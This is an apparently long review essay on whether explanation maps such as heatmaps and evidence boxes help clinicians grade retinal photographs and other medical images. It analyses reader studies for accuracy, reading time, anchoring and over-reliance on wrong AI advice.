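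Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) give more detail on eyes with disease in an earlier version of the study, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*. Nine readers graded 1,804 photographs, and each reader saw each photograph in only one of the three conditions. When DR was present, the model gave the exact grade in 57.5% of cases. The readers did so in 47.5% of cases unassisted, 56.9% with the model's grades and 61.5% with the heatmap as well, each with a margin of about 5.5 points. The heatmap added 4.6 points, which is less than the margin on either figure. If the gain is real, it matters because it took the readers past the model, which they had only matched with the grades alone.

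Taly and colleagues also list the cases in which the heatmap added something to the grades: eyes with some DR about which the model was uncertain, low-quality photographs, and proliferative disease with signs that readers often missed, such as the scars of laser treatment for abnormal vessels. This makes sense, because a reader who sees a bar chart with two bars of similar height can tell that the photograph is difficult but not where to look. Still, a researcher who searches enough subgroups will find some where a map seems to help, so these cases are better treated as candidates for a new experiment.

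### What the bar chart already explained

This experiment tested the heatmap against a strong alternative, a bar chart that told readers more than a single grade would have. In one example from Sayres and Krause (2018), *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, the specialists' panel had graded a photograph as moderate DR, but two of three unassisted ophthalmologists marked it as healthy. The model also scored "no DR" highest, but it gave some weight to "moderate". All three ophthalmologists who saw these scores, without a heatmap, gave the correct grade. Sayres and Krause suggest that the smaller bar for "moderate" may have prompted a more careful search.

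In their other example, two of three unassisted readers missed vision-threatening disease, and all three who saw the model's correct prediction caught it. The researchers picked both cases to illustrate a benefit, so we can't infer from them how often it occurs. The cases do show that a reader can use a well-presented answer as a reason to look again. A map might add more than it did here if a product displays only "refer" or "don't refer".

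The benefit also depended on the reader's specialty. Unassisted general ophthalmologists were less accurate than the algorithm, and both kinds of assistance brought them up to its level, as Rahimy told Ophthalmology Times. Retina specialists matched the algorithm on their own and exceeded it with assistance. The generalists would also have reached the algorithm's level by copying its grade every time, which makes their result less impressive. The specialists must have added some judgment of their own, though there were only four of them.

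The confidence intervals for sensitivity may show a similar convergence. The interval was 14 points wide for unassisted reading and 5 points wide with the AI's grades. If these widths mainly reflect differences between readers, as seems likely, the ophthalmologists became much more alike once they saw the same grades. Both good advice and anchoring would have this effect, and the averages can't separate them. With the heatmap, the interval widened to about 8 points, so readers may have differed in how they interpreted the colours.

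Assistance made readers more confident but slower. Nale (2018), in *Deep learning methods extend physician expertise*, reports from a conference talk on the earlier version that grading took 10 to 30 seconds longer per image. Sayres defended the extra time as part of how people make better decisions. At 20 seconds per image, though, the delay adds more than five and a half hours for every 1,000 photographs.

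According to Rahimy, grading time rose with each added level of assistance, whether or not the patient had DR. The readers did not know they were being timed, so they had no special reason to hurry. Grading time fell in all conditions as the experiment went on, most sharply with the heatmap, so some of the extra time was probably spent learning to read it. A clinician who uses the same system for months might lose much less time, but an experiment would have to last that long to show it.

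### Blue boxes and early disease

Djoumessi and colleagues tested a narrower task and a different kind of map. Six ophthalmologists with 4 to 17 years of experience decided only whether a photograph showed any DR, even mild DR. They first graded 60 photographs unaided (task 1). In task 2, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and in task 3 they also saw up to twelve boxes from the evidence map. They could use a digital magnifier in all three tasks.

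The table gives the share of correct decisions and the average time per photograph. Djoumessi and colleagues don't state the accuracies for moderate DR in the text, but these follow from the other rows because there were 20 photographs of each grade.

| | Unaided | AI's answer | AI's answer and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.611 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| No DR | 0.567 | 0.842 | 0.817 |
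| Mild DR | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.733 |
| Moderate DR (calculated) | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.808 |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The unaided readers flagged DR in 43% of the healthy eyes and 48% of the eyes with mild DR, so they could barely tell the two apart.

The choice of photographs explains part of this, because the AI had misclassified a quarter of them, and such images tend to be hard for people too. The reference labels may explain another part. The AI had trained on labels from the same source and learned their borderline between "none" and "mild". Readers who saw its answers could have scored better partly by adopting that borderline, without seeing any more lesions.

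The AI's answer raised overall accuracy by almost 15 percentage points (p = 0.0001). Adding the boxes raised it by another 2.8 points, or 10 more correct decisions out of 360, which was not significant. The AI was right on 75% of the photographs by design, so a reader who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%. The ophthalmologists did no better than that with the answer alone and slightly better with the boxes.

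For mild DR, adding the boxes raised accuracy by 11.7 points over the AI's answer alone. This was the most promising result in the study, but it wasn't significant either (p = 0.1326). Djoumessi and colleagues correctly stress that accuracy for mild DR improved significantly over unaided reading only when readers had the boxes, but those readers also had the AI's answer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boxes.

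The team did no power calculation to determine how many readings the experiment needed. If the true effect in mild DR is as large as the observed one, the study needed roughly 250 independent readings per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it, but it had 120. For the same chance of detecting the overall difference of 2.8 points, it needed about 3,500, but it had 360. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the boxes improve accuracy.

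In the introduction, Djoumessi and colleagues claim a 17.5% improvement in accuracy for mild DR, which does not match their results. Accuracy for mild DR rose by 25 points over unaided reading and by 11.7 points over the AI's answer alone. The 17.5 figure exactly matches the gain over unaided reading for all photographs, from 0.611 to 0.786. Most of that gain came from the AI's answer.

### Four seconds saved

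The evidence on speed is stronger. Readers took 4.2 seconds (26%) less per photograph with the boxes than with the answer alone (p < 0.0001). Showing the answer alone did not save time.

| | Unaided | AI's answer | AI's answer and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DR | 15.8 s | 16.3 s | 11.2 s |
| Mild DR | 15.2 s | 17.5 s | 12.1 s |
| Moderate DR | 13.8 s | 11.7 s | 10.1 s |

The boxes saved about five seconds in healthy and mildly diseased eyes, where a reader otherwise has to search the whole retina for a few dots. In moderate DR, the 1.6 seconds they saved over the answer alone were not significant. (For mild DR, the paper prints p = 0.180 for boxes against unaided reading but calls the difference significant. The confidence intervals imply a value near 0.018, so a digit has probably slipped.)

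Practice could account for some of the time saved. Djoumessi and colleagues number the tasks from one to three and do not mention varying their order. If everyone did the task with boxes last, they had already graded 120 photographs by then, and Sayres and colleagues found that grading times fell with experience in every condition. But times did not fall between the first and second tasks. Reading the AI's answer may have offset the time saved through practice in the second task, but a sudden four-second gain from practice in the third would still be odd.

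Three of the six readers were authors of the paper and had also marked lesions for the test of the boxes' precision. They did not know the correct labels, but they knew which condition they were in and what their colleagues hoped to find. This matters more for speed than for accuracy, because readers can partly control how long they take.

The statistical analysis adds some uncertainty because it accounts for the task and the grade but not for the individual photograph, although six people read each one. The description suggests that each task had its own set of 60 photographs. If the third set happened to be easier, the analysis would attribute the effect of the easier photographs to the boxes.

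### When the AI's answer was wrong

On the 15 photographs per task that the AI misclassified, readers' accuracy did not differ significantly from unaided reading when they saw the AI's answer alone (p = 0.3216) or with boxes (p = 0.4953). Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the AI's errors did not harm the readers' decisions.

It is safer to conclude only that the study detected no harm. Six readers and fifteen photographs give just 90 readings per task, so the study could have missed a fall of 14 percentage points. The readers also did worse on these photographs than on the others even without AI, and bad advice can do little further harm to someone who already gets most of the difficult cases wrong.

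Some of the AI's apparent errors may have been correct. When two clinicians examined confident false positives from the same model, they often found microaneurysms. A reader who followed the AI on such a photograph would count as misled, even if her diagnosis was correct.

The set also provides little evidence about misleading boxes in particular, because ten of the 15 photographs showed diseased eyes that the AI had called healthy, and these may have had few boxes. Only five showed healthy eyes that the AI had called diseased.

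Readers were faster with boxes than with the AI's answer alone, even when the AI was wrong (p = 0.0031). They may have checked the boxes efficiently or cut their search short. Accuracy did not clearly drop, but the small sample limits both findings.

For the photographs that the AI classified correctly, the paper reports p < 0.0001 for the boxes' effect on accuracy compared with the answer alone. But the boxes produced only 10 more correct decisions overall, and accuracy on the misclassified photographs was nearly the same with and without them. The gain on the correctly classified photographs was therefore about 10 in 270 readings, which is far too small for that p-value. The p-value may be a copying error, and it is not good evidence that the boxes improved accuracy.

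### Why the two experiments disagree about time

The table compares the effect of adding the map to the AI's answer in the two studies. The figures from Djoumessi and colleagues combine mild and moderate DR.

| | Sayres and colleagues | Djoumessi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Heatmap from integrated gradients | Up to 12 boxes from an evidence map |
| AI's answer | Scores for five grades | DR or no DR, with confidence |
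| Reader's decision | One of five grades | DR or no DR |
| Photographs without DR | 70% | 33% |
| Change in sensitivity | +1.2 points | +5.4 points |
| Change in specificity | −0.6 points | −2.5 points |
| Change in time | Longer | 4.2 s shorter |
| Confidence | Higher | No significant change |

In both experiments, readers had slightly higher sensitivity and slightly lower specificity with the map. None of these four changes is convincing alone, but together they are consistent with highlights making readers a little more willing to call an eye diseased. A clinic could get a similar effect by lowering the AI's threshold. To show that a map improves judgement, a study would need to show that readers find more disease with it at the same rate of false alarms.

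The opposite results for time probably have several causes. To choose among five grades, readers have to weigh the number and type of lesions, and a heatmap gives them one more thing to interpret. If they only have to decide whether any DR is present, they can stop at the first convincing microaneurysm, and a box may take them straight to it. The tasks clearly differed in difficulty, since the extra time in the earlier Google experiment was about as long as a whole reading in the other study. Boxes may also be easier to use than heatmaps, but nobody has compared the two with the same readers and task.

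### Two experiments on cross-sectional scans

Two studies of OCT scans also test the effect of the map separately from that of the AI's answer. In *Developing and Evaluating an AI-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis System for Retinal Disease*, Yoon, Han and colleagues (2023) asked 66 ophthalmologists to classify 100 scans as acute or chronic central serous chorioretinopathy, in which fluid collects under the retina. The ophthalmologists judged each scan unaided, then with the AI's probabilities, and then with a Grad-CAM heatmap as well.

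Average accuracy rose from 0.891 to 0.930 before the heatmap appeared and to 0.935 with it, so the heatmap accounted for just over a tenth of the improvement. Its contribution was statistically significant when the team measured performance by AUC, but it amounts to half a scan more judged correctly per ophthalmologist. Such a small difference can reach significance because the same 66 people judged the same scans each time.

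Readers also always saw the heatmap on their third look at a scan, so any correction they would have made just by looking again is credited to the heatmap. On the other hand, the AI was so accurate on these scans (AUC 0.995) that readers who had already seen its probabilities had little room to improve. Yoon and colleagues conclude that probabilities with a heatmap are more useful than probabilities alone, but their numbers support this only very weakly, and they report no reading times.

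Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, found that diagnostic accuracy was lower with an explanation map. Thirty hospital optometrists diagnosed 30 cases, ten in each condition. The map was a coloured overlay that outlined features such as fluid. The algorithm based its diagnosis on these outlines, but they did not show how much each feature contributed.

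The optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81% of readings without AI, 75% with the AI's diagnosis, and 68% with both the diagnosis and the overlay. The study deliberately included many cases where the AI was wrong or undecided, so the drop from 81% to 75% is unsurprising. But the further drop occurred in cases where the AI was right, and adding the overlay reduced correct diagnoses in those cases from 199 of 210 to 174 of 210.

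Two cases account for 16 of those 25 lost diagnoses. In one, the AI's output and the reference diagnosis were both normal, but the overlay marked traces of a thin membrane on the retina, and seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. In the other, the overlay marked small pockets of fluid in an eye with dry macular degeneration, and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form, which needs different treatment. In matched cases without the overlay, 29 of 30 agreed with the reference.

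Carmichael and colleagues note that specialists could reasonably have read both cases as the optometrists did. Each case also appeared in only one condition, so the drop depends heavily on how well the researchers matched the cases. The result is weak evidence that overlays reduce accuracy in general, but it illustrates how a correct mark can lead to a wrong diagnosis when software highlights everything it can detect and the clinician assumes that highlighted findings matter. The same could happen with a lone red dot in a fundus photograph.

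The optometrists worked remotely and took between 16 minutes and three hours to complete the 30 cases. Some were probably multitasking, so the team did not analyse speed.

### Studies that cannot isolate the map

Other retinal studies report large time savings but don't isolate the map's effect. In *Development of a Fundus Image-Based Deep Learning Diagnostic Tool* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2021), four residents diagnosed 180 fundus photographs, then read them again with the AI's results. Their accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 91.7% without the AI and from 83.9% to 92.2% with it. Reading time fell by 34% to 70%, in one case from 75 minutes to 24. The residents were never given the AI's answer without a map. They had also seen every photograph before, so memory may explain much of the time saved.

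*Artificial intelligence based prediction of first recurrence*, a 2026 study of macular degeneration, recruited 20 ophthalmologists for five reading sessions. The AI's score and the Grad-CAM map both first appeared in the fifth session, so any change there could come from either. *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, also from 2026, asked 21 specialists to rate how well heatmaps agreed with the model's diagnosis. These ratings measure plausibility, and a map that specialists rate highly may not change their accuracy or speed.

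Two further studies from 2026 test how to divide the work between people and software. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, examine whether an AI could do the first of two readings of 6,904 photographs. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* compares a human-only workflow with an AI-assisted one on a set of the same size. These comparisons of whole workflows cannot isolate the effect of an explanation map.

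The four-second difference is small compared with the time triage can save. In the triage study, ophthalmologists had to review only about 8% of the photographs for DR themselves. Making each of those readings 26% faster with boxes would save a further 2% of the original reading time.

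## What happens when the AI or its highlight is wrong?

When the AI misgrades a photograph, the ophthalmologist can be right only by disagreeing with it. Average accuracy in a reader study shows little about how often she does so, because the AI is usually right. A map that persuades her to accept more of the AI's answers will raise her accuracy when they are correct and lower it when they are wrong, and the two effects can cancel out in the average.

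### How an average can hide the harm

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as DR or no DR, the accuracy of a clinician working with an AI is

Team accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × w

Here a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its correct answers that the clinician accepts, and w is the share of its wrong answers that she rejects. The formula works because there are only two options, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. It doesn't work on the five-step DR scale, where she could reject a wrong grade 3 and choose grade 1 when the correct grade is 2.

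To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a clinician accepts 90% of the AI's correct answers and rejects 50% of its wrong ones without a map, but accepts 95% and rejects 30% with one.

| AI's accuracy | Team without the map (c = 0.90, w = 0.50) | Team with the map (c = 0.95, w = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 60% | 74.0% | 69.0% |

An explanation map could lead a clinician to accept 70% of the AI's wrong answers instead of 50%, while raising her accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI is right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a reader study would show that the map had no effect on overall accuracy, because the 20-point loss is four times the gain but the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong.

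If the AI is right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 photographs the map gives the clinician about 47 more correct decisions where the AI is right and 10 fewer where it is wrong. Her overall accuracy rises, but accuracy counts all errors equally. The map may still do more harm than good if the 47 are false alarms avoided and the 10 are cases of disease missed.

A single AI can also belong in more than one row of the table. If it is right on 95% of sharp photographs but only 60% of blurred ones, routinely accepting its answers helps patients with clear eyes but harms patients with cataracts. Researchers will miss this difference if they report only one average for all patients.

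Small changes in average accuracy are common in real experiments. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The map may have had no effect, or it may have produced larger gains and losses that nearly cancelled out.

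### Is it anchoring to follow good advice?

A clinician who accepts 95% of an AI's correct answers may simply be sensible. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to calling such behaviour a bias. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 answered 25 on average, and those who saw 65 answered 45. The wheel was irrelevant to the question, so any influence it had was a mistake, whereas an AI's answer is evidence that a clinician would be wrong to ignore.

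How much the clinician should rely on the AI depends on how accurate it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she is right on 70% of photographs alone, the AI is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, the AI is right 79% of the time, so she should accept its answer if she has nothing else to go on. If the AI is right on only 60% of photographs, it is right in just 39% of disagreements, and she should keep her own answer.

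Collins applies this argument to a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples that confirmed this. They then reversed some of the AI's predictions in the test, which reduced its accuracy to 58%. Workers who accepted the wrong predictions were acting on what the researchers had told them. In a follow-up experiment, every condition that made people less likely to accept wrong advice also made them less likely to accept correct advice. Collins thinks the more common problem is that people adjust too much. He cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

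The objection holds for the AI's answer, but it is a weaker defence of the map's effect. The answer gives the clinician information about the eye. A map helps her decide whether to believe that answer only if she can tell maps of correct answers from maps of incorrect ones. If she can, she should accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. If she accepts more of both, the map has made her more deferential but no better at spotting mistakes.

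A simple way to tell these apart is to subtract the share of wrong answers she accepts from the share of correct answers she accepts. In the invented example, the gap is 40 percentage points without the map (90 minus 50) and 25 with it (95 minus 70). She is therefore worse at telling good advice from bad when she uses the map, even if her average accuracy stays the same or rises.

### How researchers measure anchoring

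The clearest test of anchoring would copy the wheel experiment. Researchers would show the same photograph to two groups of clinicians, telling one group that the AI had graded it 0 and the other that it had graded it 3. If the groups' final grades averaged 0.8 and 1.7, for example, the three-grade difference in advice would have shifted the average by 0.9 grades, or 30% of that difference. In the wheel experiment, a difference of 55 between the numbers shifted estimates by 20, or 36%. Repeating the test with a map shown to both groups would show whether the map strengthens the effect. None of the retinal reader studies described earlier ran this test.

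Most researchers use a less direct measure, such as the distance between the clinician's final answer and the AI's. By this measure, a clinician who would have given the same answer without the AI counts as strongly anchored. Researchers can avoid this by asking for a diagnosis before they show the AI's answer and counting how often the clinician changes her diagnosis. But then her starting point is her own diagnosis, and anchoring on it, in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, would make her change it too little. If she abandons a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice, she is over-relying on the AI, which is not obviously anchoring in that sense.

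### Optometrists with wrong advice about glaucoma

Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, measured both over-reliance and distance from the AI's advice. They asked 87 optometrists to decide whether patients needed to see a glaucoma specialist within 3 months, in 3 to 12 months, or not at present. The optometrists saw each patient's eye pressure, medication, visual field results and OCT measurements of the nerve fibres around the optic disc.

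One explanation was a list of the three measurements that had counted most towards the advice, which a program worked out after the model had given its answer. The other was a scorecard that gave points for each measurement and based the advice on the total. The list resembles an attribution map because it was produced after the answer, and the scorecard resembles an evidence map because it determined the advice, though neither points to a place on an image.

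Each optometrist judged 20 cases, five in each of four conditions. In each condition with AI, the AI gave four correct recommendations and one wrong one, an accuracy of 80%. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the detailed results. The row marked "calculated" is derived from the overall agreement rates of 72%, 78% and 79%.

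| | Unaided | AI's advice | Advice and feature list | Advice and scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Accepted correct advice (calculated) | – | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Accepted wrong advice | – | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Average distance from the advice | – | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The distance is 0 if the optometrist agreed with the AI, 1 if she chose the neighbouring category, and 2 if she chose the opposite end of the scale.

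In all three conditions with AI, the optometrists accepted wrong advice at least as often as correct advice. They would have scored 80% by accepting all the advice, so Collins could fairly say that they adjusted it too much. But they adjusted it in the wrong cases, and the explanations did not help them identify the cases that needed adjusting. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three kinds of AI support.

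The 77% probably overstates the AI's influence. The models had wrongly marked three of the four misclassified eyes in the experiment as needing surgery, and an optometrist might have found those eyes alarming without any AI. The choice of eyes can't explain the rise from 77% to 92% with the feature list, because the researchers assigned the cases to the conditions at random. The rise was significant (p = 0.02), though it means only about 13 more people out of 87 accepting one wrong recommendation each. The rate with the scorecard did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the experiment does not show that an explanation built into the model is safer.

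The evidence for anchoring is weaker. Both explanations brought the optometrists significantly closer to the AI's advice, but roughly two thirds of the change in average distance came from more frequent agreement. Agreeing with an AI that is right four times out of five is usually an improvement, and the distance score doesn't separate helpful agreement from harmful anchoring.

Everyone also did the unaided cases first, so practice may account for some of the rise from 51%. It should not affect the comparison between the three kinds of support, which came in random order. The scoring rule also favoured the AI, because a decision counted as correct if it matched when the patient had surgery, which is what the models had learned to predict. An optometrist who referred a worrying eye was marked wrong if the surgeon later chose not to operate.

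The two versions of the paper report the same experiment but draw different conclusions. The preprint stresses that AI support improved referrals. It advises caution in interpreting the over-reliance results because each condition had only one wrong recommendation. It also says that the shorter distances "may suggest" anchoring, and that anchoring is not harmful in itself. The published abstract says that explanations created uncertainty about when to trust the AI, that the post hoc explanations increased over-reliance, and that both types contributed to anchoring bias. The figures above give some support to the abstract's firmer claim about the feature list, but the preprint's caution about anchoring is more convincing.

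### Chest X-rays: more accurate, but not better at catching errors

The most informative experiments on image maps come from other parts of medicine. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 113 radiologists into two groups. Both groups looked for lung lesions in the same 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which had a lesion, and saw an AI score between 0 and 100. One group also saw a heatmap.

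The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8% (p = 0.010). Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on images with lesions and accuracy on images without them, so the 43 healthy images don't dominate. Lesion detection was 90.4% in both groups, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms.

The same team ran a parallel experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory, who looked for defects in photographs of circuit boards. The table shows how often each group accepted the AI's correct answers and its wrong ones, and the difference between those two rates.

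| | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, AI score | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 |
| Radiologists, AI score | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 |

The factory workers became much better at telling good advice from bad. The radiologists mostly became more willing to agree with the AI. They accepted more of its correct answers but also more of its wrong ones, and the gap between the two barely widened.

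According to the paper's discussion, heatmaps helped because experts followed the AI more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong, but only the factory workers did both. In defending post hoc explanations, Hatherley and colleagues quote that claim as a description of the radiologists, who in fact overruled wrong answers less often with heatmaps (50.8%) than without them (57.7%). This drop is uncertain because the AI's published error rates imply that it was wrong on only five X-rays. The difference is therefore about a third of an image per radiologist, and the team reports no significance test for it. Still, the result does not support the idea that heatmaps helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

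The formula shows why the average rose anyway. The AI got 45 of the 50 answers right, so a is 0.9. Team accuracy is 0.9 × 0.724 + 0.1 × 0.577, or about 71%, without the heatmap, and 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.508, or about 79%, with it. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, the heatmap would improve accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 42% of the time. Deferring more to the AI helped on this task, and since the AI alone scored 90%, the radiologists could have gained even more by deferring more often.

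Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a worse kind of AI error in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and X-rays. The Hospitalist reports that 226 saw AI predictions with heatmaps and 231 saw predictions alone. Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from models the team had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

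The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, or 4.4 with a heatmap. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps. *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* reports a loss of 9.1 points with heatmaps, which was not significantly different.

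In this case, the heatmaps for the model that responded to age highlighted bones, whose density changes as people grow older, and left the lungs largely unmarked. Explanation maps should help most in this situation, because they correctly show that the model is relying on the wrong evidence. Yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, had described this kind of check as a way for explanations to reduce the risk of biased models. It did not work reliably here, perhaps because many of the participants had never had to judge an AI by which area it highlighted.

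### Mammograms with altered advice

A 2026 experiment on mammograms suggests the opposite. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 examinations, first alone, then with an AI, and finally with the AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The sessions were at least a month apart. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted the AI's recommendation for 30% of the examinations by one category on a scale modelled on BI-RADS, which radiologists use to rate how suspicious a mammogram looks.

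AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how a research team separated two effects. In half of the altered readings, the radiologist saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, and the team counted how often she followed it, which they called automation bias. In the other half, she recorded her own assessment first, and the team counted how often she changed a correct assessment to match the wrong recommendation, which they called an anchoring-related bias.

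| Altered cases | AI's recommendation | Recommendation and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI first: followed wrong advice | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI second: gave up a correct assessment | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps coincided with half as many biased decisions, but 63 of the 360 altered readings with heatmaps still led to one. That is a little over one in six, which AuntMinnieEurope rounds to one in five. The least experienced radiologists benefited most, with their automation bias falling from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced were still biased in about one altered case in six. With only two radiologists at each experience level, these comparisons are very rough.

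The rates in the two rows look similar but are not directly comparable. The 61 changes in the lower row were possible only where the radiologist's first assessment was correct. If about 86% of first assessments were correct in the altered cases, as in the unaltered ones, those changes would be about 39% of the correct first assessments. In the upper row, some radiologists who "followed" wrong advice may have held the same wrong opinion independently.

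The halving may also exaggerate the effect of the heatmaps. Readers saw them in the last of three sessions with the same examinations, after more practice with this AI and more chances to learn that it was often wrong. The team's adjusted odds ratio for automation bias was 0.56, whereas the raw counts give 0.38. The adjusted ratio would mean a fall from 36.1% to about 24%, rather than to 17.8%.

### Skin images: clinicians did best without an explanation

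Researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia published a broader comparison in Nature Medicine in August 2026. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that they showed people an AI's prediction and confidence for images of skin disease, either alone or with one type of explanation, which was a heatmap, similar images from a collection, or a short text by a language model.

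Every type of explanation made lay people more accurate, mainly because they deferred to the AI. Written explanations were especially persuasive and raised confidence even when the AI was wrong. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice, and they performed best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. However, lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians listed possible diagnoses for a skin condition, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the task rather than medical training.

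The team also found that the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, while people did better on images with unusual features or irrelevant artefacts. If the same holds for fundus photographs, a clinician should give the AI more weight on a faint microaneurysm than on a photograph with an obvious smudge. A heatmap on the smudge might help her decide how much weight to give the AI, but the clinicians in this study did not, on the whole, benefit from that kind of help.

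### What could reconcile these results

Part of the conflict disappears when we count the AI's correct and wrong answers separately. Senoner's radiologists became more accurate with heatmaps but overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. This does not contradict Jabbour's study, in which heatmaps helped slightly with a good model and did not reliably protect against a bad one. The larger disagreement is with Pesapane's experiment, the only one of the three medical X-ray studies in which heatmaps clearly reduced harm from wrong advice.

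How Pesapane's team created the errors could explain this. They changed the AI's recommendation after the network had produced it, and nothing in the published account suggests that they also changed the heatmap. If they didn't, the map would still have shown the evidence for the original recommendation, which was often correct. Suppose the network rated a mass as suspicious and highlighted it strongly, and the researchers then lowered the rating. A radiologist who compared the two would see that the low rating didn't fit the strong highlight.

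When an AI makes a real mistake, the map comes from the same faulty calculation as the answer. A network that mistakes a dust speck for a microaneurysm will output "mild DR" and may well highlight the speck, so the highlight agrees with the wrong grade. Pesapane's result is good evidence that a map can help when an answer doesn't match the network's own evidence, but much weaker evidence that it can help with a retinal AI's ordinary errors.

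How well people catch the AI's errors also depends on how easily they can check the highlighted spot. A factory worker who looks at a red patch on a circuit board can usually see whether a component is missing. A small shadow on a chest X-ray is harder to judge, and the radiologists in the chest X-ray task became almost no better at spotting wrong answers. Retinal highlights probably vary in the same way. An ophthalmologist can dismiss a recurring smudge, but when a dot could be either a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, she has only her first impression to weigh against the AI's opinion. The loss of accuracy in healthy eyes that Sayres and colleagues saw with their heatmap would fit this explanation.

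Expertise probably matters too, but only if it is in the decision being made. In the skin study, lay people deferred to the AI while clinicians resisted it. Gomez's experienced optometrists accepted most of the wrong advice about a decision that glaucoma specialists normally make. An optometrist who grades retinal photographs every day may behave more like the dermatology clinicians, and a general practitioner who sees one a month more like the lay people. No study here compares such groups on the same retinal images.

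The effect of timing is less clear. In the skin study, people relied more on the AI when they saw the explanation before forming their own opinion. In the mammography experiment, radiologists gave up correct assessments about as often as they followed wrong advice that came first. But as explained above, those two rates measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether timing matters.

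Senoner and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gain in Jabbour's study, where heatmaps added only 1.5 points to the benefit of the ordinary model. The same clinicians also saw biased models, which may have made them distrust the ordinary one. This is plausible and would apply to any experiment with many AI errors, so such experiments could underestimate over-reliance in daily practice, where the AI is wrong less often.

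### Lesions without a mark

All these studies concern marks or answers that a clinician can inspect. When the AI misses a lesion, she has no mark to check, and its absence may reassure her. In an eye-tracking study of mammography, this kind of error was the most harmful.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 readers from the British breast screening programme interpreted 60 cases without AI, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The product's lesion markers were outlines around suspicious regions, each scored from 0 to 100, and it showed only those that scored 10 or more. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the set: 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 false alarms.

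The readers' median sensitivity for the missed cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. Practice can't explain the drop, because it should have improved the second reading, which was the one with AI.

The readers' specificity on the false alarms rose from 21% to 39%, even though the AI had marked something in every one of these healthy women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows an example that may explain why. Six of the ten readers wrongly recalled a woman when they read her mammogram unaided, but only two did so when the AI had marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Readers may have taken a low score to mean that the AI had examined the spot and found little wrong.

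Another, simpler possible cause of both changes is that readers recalled fewer women in the second round, whether or not the women had cancer. This general shift may explain some of the lost sensitivity. But recall fell by 32 points for women with missed cancers and by 18 points for women with false alarms, so the lack of a correct mark probably did harm of its own. Readers always saw the marks and scores together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

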